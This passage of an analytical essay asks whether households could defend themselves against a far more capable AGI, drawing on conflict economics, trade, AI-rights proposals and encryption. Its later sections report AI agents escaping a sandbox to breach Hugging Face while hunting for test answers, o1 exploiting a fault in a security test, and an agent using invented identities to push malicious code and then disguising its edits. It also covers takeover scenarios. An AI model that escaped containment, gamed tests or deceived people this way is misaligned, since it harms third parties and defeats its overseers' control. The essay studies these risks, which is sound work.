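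Many threats fail because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. Somebody who has lost $1,000 has little reason to spend $5,000 on a lawyer, and the AGI would know this. A large shop may prosecute a shoplifter at a loss because other thieves will hear about it, but a household seldom has enough disputes to build that kind of reputation.

A defense that makes the attack itself harder doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to retaliate. Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), suggests that weaker parties may be able to coexist with stronger ones because setting a problem is easier than solving it. The argument assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture which implies that for some problems an answer can be checked quickly but no method always finds one quickly. The long random password in the earlier reply to Williams is also much easier to set than to guess. If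 its characters are chosen from 62 letters and digits, each extra one takes the owner one more keystroke and multiplies the number of possible passwords by 62. This doesn't help if the AGI can trick the owner into revealing the password.

### When the poorer side gains ground

A person's power to hurt the AGI, treated as fixed so far, also depends on how hard they choose to fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its position relative to the richer side because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. He uses this to explain why political struggles often move income from the rich to the poor.

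In a simple model, a poorer side can end up equal to a richer one. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, then receives a share of everything produced equal to its share of the fighting effort. If the richer side starts with 60 units and the poorer with 40, each does best by putting 25 into fighting. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each, which leaves both worse off than before.

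The effect can be even larger when the gap is wide. Suppose the richer side starts with 99 and the poorer with 1. The poorer side puts everything into fighting, while the richer side does best by putting in only 9, because fighting more would leave it less to produce with. The richer side produces 90 with the rest, and the poorer side gets a tenth of that, so it ends up with 9 after starting with 1.

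The paradox disappears if the conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in effort brings a large lead in winnings. The model can represent decisiveness by raising each side's effort to a power *m* before calculating the shares. The examples above use *m* = 1. With *m* = 4, the richer side spends about 3.3 and the poorer side ends up with about 0.8, which is less than it started with. With *m* = 10, the richer side spends under 2 and leaves the poorer side with about 0.2.

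An AGI's skill has a similar effect. If *m* is again 1 and each unit of the AGI's effort does as much as 100 units of the person's, the person roughly breaks even. If each unit does as much as 10,000, the person loses about nine-tenths of what they had. Individuals would therefore do best in slow disputes where persistence counts, such as a long court case, and worst where a single move settles the matter, such as the overnight theft of their savings.

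The model also puts the AGI's wealth at stake, so the poorer side has a great deal to win and fights harder than the AGI. But a household defending its home usually has no chance of taking the AGI's data centres. If the two sides fought only over a house worth $100,000 to each, the household would fight no harder than the AGI. If they were equally skilled, each would spend $25,000 and have an even chance. If the AGI's effort were 99 times as effective, each would spend only $990, and the AGI would win 99% of the time.

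A household might spend more than the AGI on the fight if it cared more about the house. Suppose losing the house would hurt the household as much as losing $1 million. Spending about $83,000, ten times as much as the AGI, would then be worthwhile to raise the chance of keeping the house from 1% to about 9%, though many households don't have that much money.

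## Whether trade and law would make defence unnecessary

A shopkeeper who could easily overpower a customer usually has no wish to, because selling pays better and the law punishes robbery. The second part of premise 4 is that neither trade nor law would restrain an AGI or its owner in this way. Some writers disagree because they expect an AGI to gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Others expect AIs to need property law for their dealings with one another, and hope the same law would protect people.

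### How a weaker party gains from trade

The case for trade starts from *comparative advantage*, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage at a task if it gives up less of other things by doing the task than its trading partner would. The weaker party can have this advantage even if it is slower at everything. Suppose that an AGI's machines and a person can both grow food and repair equipment:

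| | Meals per hour | Repairs per hour | Meals given up for one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI's machines | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Working alone for eight hours, the person can grow eight meals. If the AGI trades five meals for each repair, the person can do eight repairs in that time instead and get 40 meals. Growing those meals takes the AGI's machines 24 minutes, but doing the eight repairs would have taken them 48. The AGI therefore saves 24 minutes of machine time, even though its machines do repairs ten times as fast as the person.

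In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who applied Fearon's model of war to AI, give an everyday example. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

### Wages too low to live on, and land worth taking

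Under Ricardo's theorem, trading is better than not trading, but the weaker party may still not be able to live on the proceeds. In the example, the AGI would never give more than 80 meals for the day's repairs, because its machines could grow 80 meals in the 48 minutes they save. If the machines improved to 400 repairs an hour, the person's eight repairs would save the machines only 72 seconds, enough time to grow two meals. A person with land could go back to growing eight meals a day. Someone with only labour to sell would have to accept less than two, which is better than nothing but not enough to live on.

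The theorem also assumes that both parties keep what they start with. Suppose the person's land would be worth two machine-hours a day to the AGI as a site for solar panels. To seize it, the AGI would give up 160 machine-hours once, including any penalty, and lose the trade in repairs. That trade saves the AGI 0.4 machine-hours a day, so seizing the land would leave it with 1.6 more a day than trading does. The AGI would recover the 160 machine-hours in 100 days, and after that it would be better off than if it had kept trading.

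The AGI could also rent the land. If it gave the person one machine-hour a day in rent, they would receive 100 meals a day without working. The AGI would gain one machine-hour a day from the land and could still save 0.4 by buying repairs. Seizing the land would then bring in only 0.6 machine-hours a day more, so the AGI would need about 267 days to recover the machine-hours it spent on seizure. An AGI that planned further ahead than that would still seize the land unless doing so required more machine-hours.

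People whose labour is worth nothing could live comfortably if they owned something valuable and an AGI respected their ownership. But the gains from trade may not be enough to make the AGI respect it.

### Sunlight and horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes both points about the theorem in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He is responding to the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has plenty of energy elsewhere. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He also won't pay $77 for a cookie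 if he can buy one for less elsewhere, however much he would enjoy it.

Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which trade cuts the stronger country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But he points out that the weaker party's labour may be worth less than the land or sunlight it depends on. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but this would not always have made Europe richer. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and some went to glue factories.

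The comparison with horses fits people who have only their labour to sell, but it fits landowners less well, because a horse could not own a field and rent it out. Yudkowsky would probably answer that a landowner's title is worthless unless somebody can enforce it.

An AGI would also give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, so even slight concern for people could be enough to save them. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. He denies only that a large Solar System makes an AI more likely to care. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in gifts of $77, the money would run out before he had made three billion of them, and most possible causes would get nothing. This comparison treats humanity as one cause among countless others, but a system that people had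 built and trained on their own writing might not see it that way.

Some AIs might also be content with a modest supply of energy. Yudkowsky replies that companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one, and that a lazy AI might build an ambitious helper to save itself effort. He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that training already produces persistence. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a fault. The model found a second fault, which let it start the program itself and make it output the answer. The test shows that o1 persisted at a task it had been given. It is weak evidence that an AI would want ever more energy, which is a different trait.

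### Why people don't trade with ants

Another common objection to relying on trade is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks this is not because ants have nothing to offer. They could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, finding leaks inside walls and keeping other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a million ants could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, and American cleaners charge around $35 an hour. People can't take most of this work by force, because killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

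According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. An AGI would not have this problem with people, because it could talk to them.

Grace admits that the comparison is also too kind to people, because ants can do things that people can't, while people may eventually have no skill that AIs lack. She doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might have niche uses for a while. She also thinks that even a useless creature can strike a bargain if it can get out of the way. If people could tell ants to leave a house, they might put out honey in the garden instead of poison in the kitchen.

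An AGI that wanted a family's land might warn them to leave and even pay for their move. This would be a good deal for ants that had wandered into the house, but a bad one for the family, who would escape harm by giving up a home they owned.

### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could stay valuable even after AIs surpass people at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It would be better than people at maintaining its own computers, but any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. Since it would never run out of primes to look for, however clever it became, it might pay people to do the maintenance.

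Trade and law would make defence unnecessary only if the AI is short of something that people use little of. An AI that was short of specialised chips could employ people without using up its chips, because people don't need them to live. But if it was short of energy, every worker would use up some of the energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

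The difference between chips and energy may not last. Making more chips takes electricity, land and factories, so an AI that was short of chips might soon need those too. An AI that employed people for manual work could also use copies of itself to design better robots. Salib and Goldstein claim only that people might keep a comparative advantage for longer than most writers expect.

Even if AIs needed human workers for centuries, they would not need any particular worker. Suppose a household owns $100,000, and trading with it earns an AGI $1,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $20,000 today, so the AGI would gain by robbing the household, and could then hire somebody else. Robbing the household would be unprofitable only if the AGI's other trading partners would hear about it and ask for better terms, or if the law would punish it.

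### Contracts as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein use a game to explain why today's law might lead to war between people and AIs. An AI is now the property of a company, which can switch it off or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. An AI with the wrong goals therefore has reason to strike first, and people have reason to strike before it does. The payoffs, which they chose for illustration, are these:

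| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever one side does, the other gains by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Peace would have given them 3,000.

Promising not to switch AIs off at will might not solve the problem. In the original game, people who exploit AIs without resistance get 5,000, and they could offer the AIs 1,500 of this to keep the peace. The AIs would get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting back, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such offer would work, because giving the AIs the 1,000 they needed would leave people with less than 3,000. AIs would also doubt the promise, because people would be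 better off breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They don't expect a contract against war to hold, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Ordinary contracts, such as one that trades computing power for a new vaccine, are small enough for courts to enforce. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

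Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 in total. With daily exchanges, that rate comes to about 20% a year, and many investors discount less than that, but almost nobody has a discount rate as low as 0.06% a year, which yearly exchanges would require.

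Trust would also remain a problem, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking only when the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. If peace is worth 5,001, that chance must be below about 0.1%.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less violence today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups traded in the past. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neighbours may trade more because they are already peaceful, and the experiment measured votes instead of violence. In both cases, each group could also hurt the other, which a household could hardly do to an AGI.

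Barnett (2024) wrote in a forum post, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that an early version of Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which is also interested in cooperation, warns that people could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpassed them. This is a serious difficulty for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because even small contracts need a court that can make the stronger party pay. They partly anticipate it. They would refuse AIs any right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their abilities private, because a sudden growth in power could remove the AIs' reason to trade.

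The proposal also does little about an owner who uses an obedient AGI to rob people. The owner already has the right to make contracts and hold property, and giving the AGI the same rights would not change what the owner wants.

### Property law among AIs

Law might protect people who have nothing to sell. In a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and could not fight off the local population. They mainly need the locals to respect their property, and the locals have their own reasons to want property to be safe. Hanson argued that if robots applied the same law to people as to each other, people could live well on what they owned.

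The argument depends on a world with many AIs, none of which could safely attack the rest. Each would own computers and power stations that the others might want. An AI that helped to rob the weakest owners could have reason to worry that it would be next. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract between people and AIs, and similarly expects AIs to value the contract as protection against one another as well as against people.

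Even a small risk to themselves could deter AIs from seizing people's wealth. Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. Seizing people's share would make the AIs about 1% richer. If the seizure also raised each AI's own risk of losing everything by a tenth of a percentage point a year, its expected losses would exceed its gain after about ten years. If people owned only a millionth of the world's wealth, an extra risk of one in ten million a year would have the same effect. As the gap in premise 3 grew, people would become easier to rob, but AIs would also gain relatively less by robbing them. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's sunlight example, a superintelligence would leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth if closing it put more than 4.5 ten-billionths of its income at risk.

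But AIs could rewrite the law so that it protected only them. Robbing humans would then set no precedent that threatened AIs, as long as every AI believed that the law would continue to protect all of them. Human societies have often confiscated the property of one group while protecting everyone else's. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent. Its victims had to surrender everything they owned, and the Inquisition used the money to find more victims.

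Defenders of Hanson's view can reply that the damage also hurt people who dealt with the victims. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, writes that lenders could not recover their money from a merchant whom the Inquisition had imprisoned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Similarly, an AI that had put solar panels on a field rented from a person would lose them if another AI seized the land, and an AI that had lent the person money would lose its security. If many powerful AIs had a stake in a person's property, they would have a reason to object to its seizure.

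But the damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition. It had a good deal of independence, and Emmer writes that the king and the nobility could do little about the Church's policies. The Inquisition kept the wealth it confiscated, while other people lost the trade. An AI might break the law for the same reason, if it took all of a household's savings but bore only a small part of the harm from reduced confidence in the law.

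People would start with the advantage of owning nearly everything. To exclude them, AIs that inherited a working system of property would have to agree on a new one, and they might find it easier to keep the old one. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without a vote keep their property in most countries. They attribute this to the benefits of trading with them, which a ruinous tax would destroy. People with nothing left to trade would lack that protection and would have to rely on the AIs' fear of one another, which would not restrain a single AGI far ahead of all the others.

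### Taking an AI's property away

Property might also make AIs easier to punish. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI without rights has nothing to lose, because it expects people to switch it off whether or not it behaves well. In Shulman's formula, cooperating is worth no more to such an AI than a failed attack, so it would attack at almost any odds. An AI that could keep what it earned would have something to lose, so it would need a better chance of success before it attacked.

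*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company called an A-corp. People would own it, AIs would run it, and it would hold the money and computing power that the AIs needed. Every contract or payment would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. If an agent working for an A-corp cheated a household, the household could find out which company to sue and who owned it.

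Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources usually serves as a warning. Arbel and colleagues argue that it also gives the law a way to influence AIs, because an AI that loses its money and computing power can no longer pursue its goals. An AI managing a company would therefore try to avoid having to pay damages even if it cared nothing for the law. It would also be careful about which other AIs it trusted with the company's property, and companies that trusted the wrong ones would tend to go bankrupt.

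Every A-corp would have a registered human owner, which answers part of LoPucki's worry about companies that no human controls. Registration doesn't solve the problem of companies that own too little to pay damages. Although courts could sometimes go further, Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's liability to the value of the company. They are willing to raise that limit if experience shows it is necessary.

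An AGI committing theft would also have no reason to attach a certificate to it. To catch AIs that avoided the system, governments would have to control things those AIs needed afterwards. Arbel and colleagues suggest requiring an A-corp for access to chokepoints such as computing power and American markets. An AGI with stolen money would then have trouble spending it on servers.

The strength of this hold would depend on which rights AIs received. *Against Coercion* proposes giving an AI ownership of its trained parameters and the computing resources it needs to exist, and making this right as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A court could then fine the AI but could not take either of these. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to experts who fear that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. It proposes balancing an AI's rights against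 people's and requiring due process, and argues that shutting down a dangerous AI would be at least as safe and feasible under such a system as if AIs had no rights.

A legal power to shut down an AGI or seize its computers is useful only while somebody can carry it out. An AGI that rents its servers can lose them in an afternoon if the company that owns them obeys a court order. But after years of honest trade, the AGI might own its data centres, its power stations and the machines that guard them. A household that won a judgment against it would then need a government strong enough to enforce it.

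## Defences that cost less than the attack

A household that could block an AGI's attacks would be safe from them even without a government to enforce its rights. Premise 5 is that no individual has a defence that works despite the gap between them and an AGI. One reason to believe this is Williams's suggestion that an AGI might solve any problem a person could set. Encryption is the clearest counterexample to that suggestion, because anyone with a cheap phone can set a problem that, as far as anybody knows, all the world's computers together could not solve.

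### A key that is easy to make and very hard to find

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. A typical key is a string of 128 random bits, each 0 or 1, and a phone can make one almost instantly. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker can do little better than try them one by one.

Suppose an AGI tries to guess a 128-bit encryption key with a machine that tests a billion billion keys a second. On average it would have to try half the possible keys, which would take about 5.4 trillion years, or roughly 390 times the age of the universe. Even a million such machines would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key within ten years. If each guess used a trillionth of a joule, trying half the keys would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 280,000 years.

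Accumulating more computing power would hardly help an AGI guess an encryption key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none to the user's, so a person could keep up with an AGI whose computing power doubled every year by adding one bit a year. Many people already use 256-bit keys, which allow for 128 more doublings than 128-bit keys.

Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to finding a key. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because that conjecture concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and encryption needs almost every key to be hard to find. The evidence against a shortcut is that people have looked for one and failed. The United States adopted AES, the most widely used encryption method, in 2001, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key. An AGI much better at mathematics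 might find something they missed. A large quantum computer could in principle find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸. Quantum computers are a greater danger to the methods that strangers use to agree on a key over the internet, and engineers have started to replace those methods.

Governments have also found it hard to keep encryption from ordinary people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dropped the restrictions.

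### Ways round the key

An AGI that can't find an encryption key may still be able to get the information without it. It could exploit a fault in the software that uses the key, steal the owner's phone while it is unlocked, or persuade the owner to hand over the information. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that persuasion may be the easiest of these. Someone with an obedient AGI could also send a person to threaten whoever holds the key, and stronger encryption wouldn't prevent that.

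Some cheap devices reduce the danger of persuasion by leaving their owners with nothing useful to reveal. A hardware security key, which costs around $30, proves its owner's identity without showing them the secret stored inside. It responds only to the website where they registered it, so a convincing copy of a bank's login page can't use it. A person can also set up their digital money so that spending it requires any two of three keys, then keep one key and give the others to two different relatives. An AGI would then have to deceive two people instead of one, though it might still succeed.

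Encryption protects information, but most of what a household owns is not information. A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records, so a thief can steal the money by deceiving a bank clerk, without access to the customer's files. An attacker can also delete encrypted files without reading them, so their owner needs an offline copy.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Faulty software is the most important of these gaps, because nearly all digital defences depend on software. Whether better tools for finding faults would help attackers or defenders more is a question about the offence–defence balance, a term that people also use for things other than the two sides' spending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that it can refer to the incentive to attack, the amount of damage, or how open a party is to coercion. The paper argues that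 pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours now.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it, so building the other half makes it much more than twice as effective. They expect increased spending by both sides to favour attackers at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and defenders later, once few gaps are left.

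Their model of software works the same way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*,

where neither *A* nor *D* can be larger than *N*. With 100 flaws, the results are these:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds all 100 |
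|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | About 1 | 1 |

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the defender finds and fixes only 10, an attacker who can find ten times as many still has 90 ways in. If the defender fixes 99, the attacker's greater skill hardly helps, because only one flaw is left. A defender can therefore be safe from a much cleverer attacker if the number of flaws is limited. But the defender has to find almost all of them, because a single flaw may be enough to break in.

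Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, at most one division can fight effectively at each, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. If both sides have two divisions, the defender can put only a fifth of a division at each point, and the attacker can break through at two of them. If the defender has five divisions, it can put half a division at each point. An attacker would then need more than one division at a point, so it can't break through however many divisions it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow this pattern, but that missile defence probably doesn't.

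The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If programmers keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little training now use AI to write software, and that some of the resulting poor code ends up in businesses and open-source projects. There may also be flaws that only the AGI can find. If five of the 100 flaws were of this kind, the defender could not remove them with any amount of ordinary effort.

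The defender also has to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection for organisations with few resources and old systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is reassuring only if both sides keep investing. An attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. Most households are in that defender's position, since hardly any look for flaws in their own software.

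### Buterin's case that people would not stand still

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". It includes protection against disease, more secure software, better ways to check information, and sturdier physical infrastructure. Much of its appeal is that no central authority has to decide who is dangerous. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), a conversation with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, he discusses "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

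In July 2025 Buterin applied this thinking to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI far ahead of people kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet in the same scenario, people have cures for cancer and even ageing by about 2029. He argues that a civilisation with such medicine would also be much better at stopping disease, hacking and manipulation, so none of the three would guarantee the AI's victory.

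His argument about disease relies on combining several measures, none of which has to be perfect. Suppose a new disease were about as contagious as measles, with each person infecting 15 others. If cleaner air cut infections to a quarter, quick testing cut them to a third, and better immunity cut them to two-thirds, each case would infect 15 × ¼ × ⅓ × ⅔ people, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. On hacking, he points to a long decline in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code and expects defenders to win in the end. He expects people to have their own AI systems to help protect them against manipulation.

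Buterin rightly argues that a forecast that assumes ten years of progress in attack should also assume progress in defence. But an invention protects people only once it is in use. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and regulators first allowed its general use that December. Installing air-cleaning equipment in every school, train and office would take much longer than inventing it, and an attacker could strike before the work was finished. If only half of those places had the equipment, the disease could keep spreading in the others.

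Progress may also help attackers more than defenders in some fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours offence and that AI may tilt it further that way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason. Even a very good AI model might not easily find a cure for a toxic substance designed with a weaker one. In such a field, defenders could lose even if they were more skilled than the attackers.

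A physical attack might need no cleverness. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the time needed to search for it, whereas doubling the thickness of a door might only roughly double the time needed to cut through it. If a machine can cut through an ordinary door in two minutes, a door ten times as thick would hold it for about 20, which is long enough for the police to arrive if they respond. Buterin's measures against disease, hacking and manipulation would do little against an owner who could afford a hundred such machines.

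Buterin himself doesn't think defensive technology makes superintelligence safe. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that in August, a month after his reply, he warned that people are not good enough at agreeing on values to ensure such a system would benefit everyone.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test of hacking skill and looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw.

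Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign began early on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July, after about two and a half days inside. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the breach through monitoring software that used a language model to separate real warning signs from everyday noise. Several signs together revealed the attack. Much of the break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

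Hugging Face also used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several login credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

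Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. This made little difference, because the agents lost almost nothing when an attempt failed and could quickly try something else. Even a defence that stopped 99.9% of independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of stopping 5,000 in a row.

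The breach is better evidence that defenders can detect an attack than that they can prevent one. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, but it took days to remove agents that were not trying to harm it. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who found that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the result. Agents trying to destroy data would have had the same two and a half days. OpenAI was even slower, as its staff began to see signs of the escape on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A household that relied on an AGI's owner to notice such an attack could have waited more than a week.

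Decoys are a cheap way to notice an intruder sooner. *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, recommends planting false accounts and passwords because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, so any use of it is a strong warning. By contrast, each early probe in the Hugging Face attack looked too minor to investigate. A household could plant a decoy too, but somebody would have to be awake to respond to the warning.

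### The maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

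In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Separately, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

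Here, a person with few resources defeated a capable and persistent AI by saying no. The maintainer could read the code and reject it without winning the argument, whereas the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly couldn't tell the AI's true claims from its false ones. A bank customer has a similar advantage if they always hang up on callers who claim to be from the bank and ring the number printed on their card.

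But a single refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse. If maintainers turned down only one such request in 20, a single trial would still have a 5% chance of ending in refusal. An attacker can also ask many people. If each of 100 maintainers would refuse 99% of the time, the chance that at least one would approve the code is about 63%. Everyone who used that person's project might then install the code, including people who had never spoken to the attacker.

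AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its first alert, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for three days, since 25 July. It found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being alert. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

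### Whether repairs are keeping up

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some reason for hope if AI helps defenders fix software faster than it helps attackers exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski report several successes. In a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found and fixed flaws in real open-source software. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM has found that organisations that use AI extensively in security save an average of more than $2 million per breach, though such organisations may also be better run in other ways.

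Woodward and Rogoyski, however, think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Anthropic says a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If tools found 100 flaws a month in a program and its developers could fix only 60, they would have 480 known flaws left to fix after a year. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk to anyone who doesn't install it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong.

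Woodward and Rogoyski also write that AI does not yet break into systems with basic protections in place. The attacks they have in mind used old weaknesses, such as missing updates and unchanged default passwords. This is encouraging for households, which can fix both for free. But the flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet was new, so basic precautions would not have closed it. There is good evidence that AI can both repair and attack software, but so far no direct measurement shows that repair is ahead.

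### What a person can buy alone

A household can buy some of these defences by itself, but many work well only if other people do their part.

| Threat | What a household can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads or deletes its files | Encrypt them and keep an offline copy | Software makers repair flaws |
| Someone empties its bank account | Use a hardware key and ring the bank to check requests | The bank protects its own systems and questions odd transfers |
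| An airborne disease | Wear a good mask and filter the air at home | Schools, shops and trains clean their air, and health agencies look for new diseases |
| A break-in | Fit a stronger door and an alarm | The police come |

Premise 5 is too strong, because a person with free software and some care can protect a file's contents from a far cleverer party. It is much closer to the truth for money, health and the home, which most households would most fear losing.

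Even people who use encryption depend on others, because very few can check that their phone's software is free of faults. Relying on others can also make defence cheap, because the cost is shared. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $1 million on a method for emptying bank accounts and could then use it on every customer. If the bank has a million customers and spends $1 million fixing the flaw behind that method, it protects them all for $1 each, although none of them could have paid for the repair alone.

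However, the supplier has to think the repair is worth making. A company may stop updating a phone after several years, leaving owners who can't afford a new one with every flaw that attackers discover afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise argue that defensive AI goes to those who can get it, pay for it and run it.

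## Individuals with AI systems of their own

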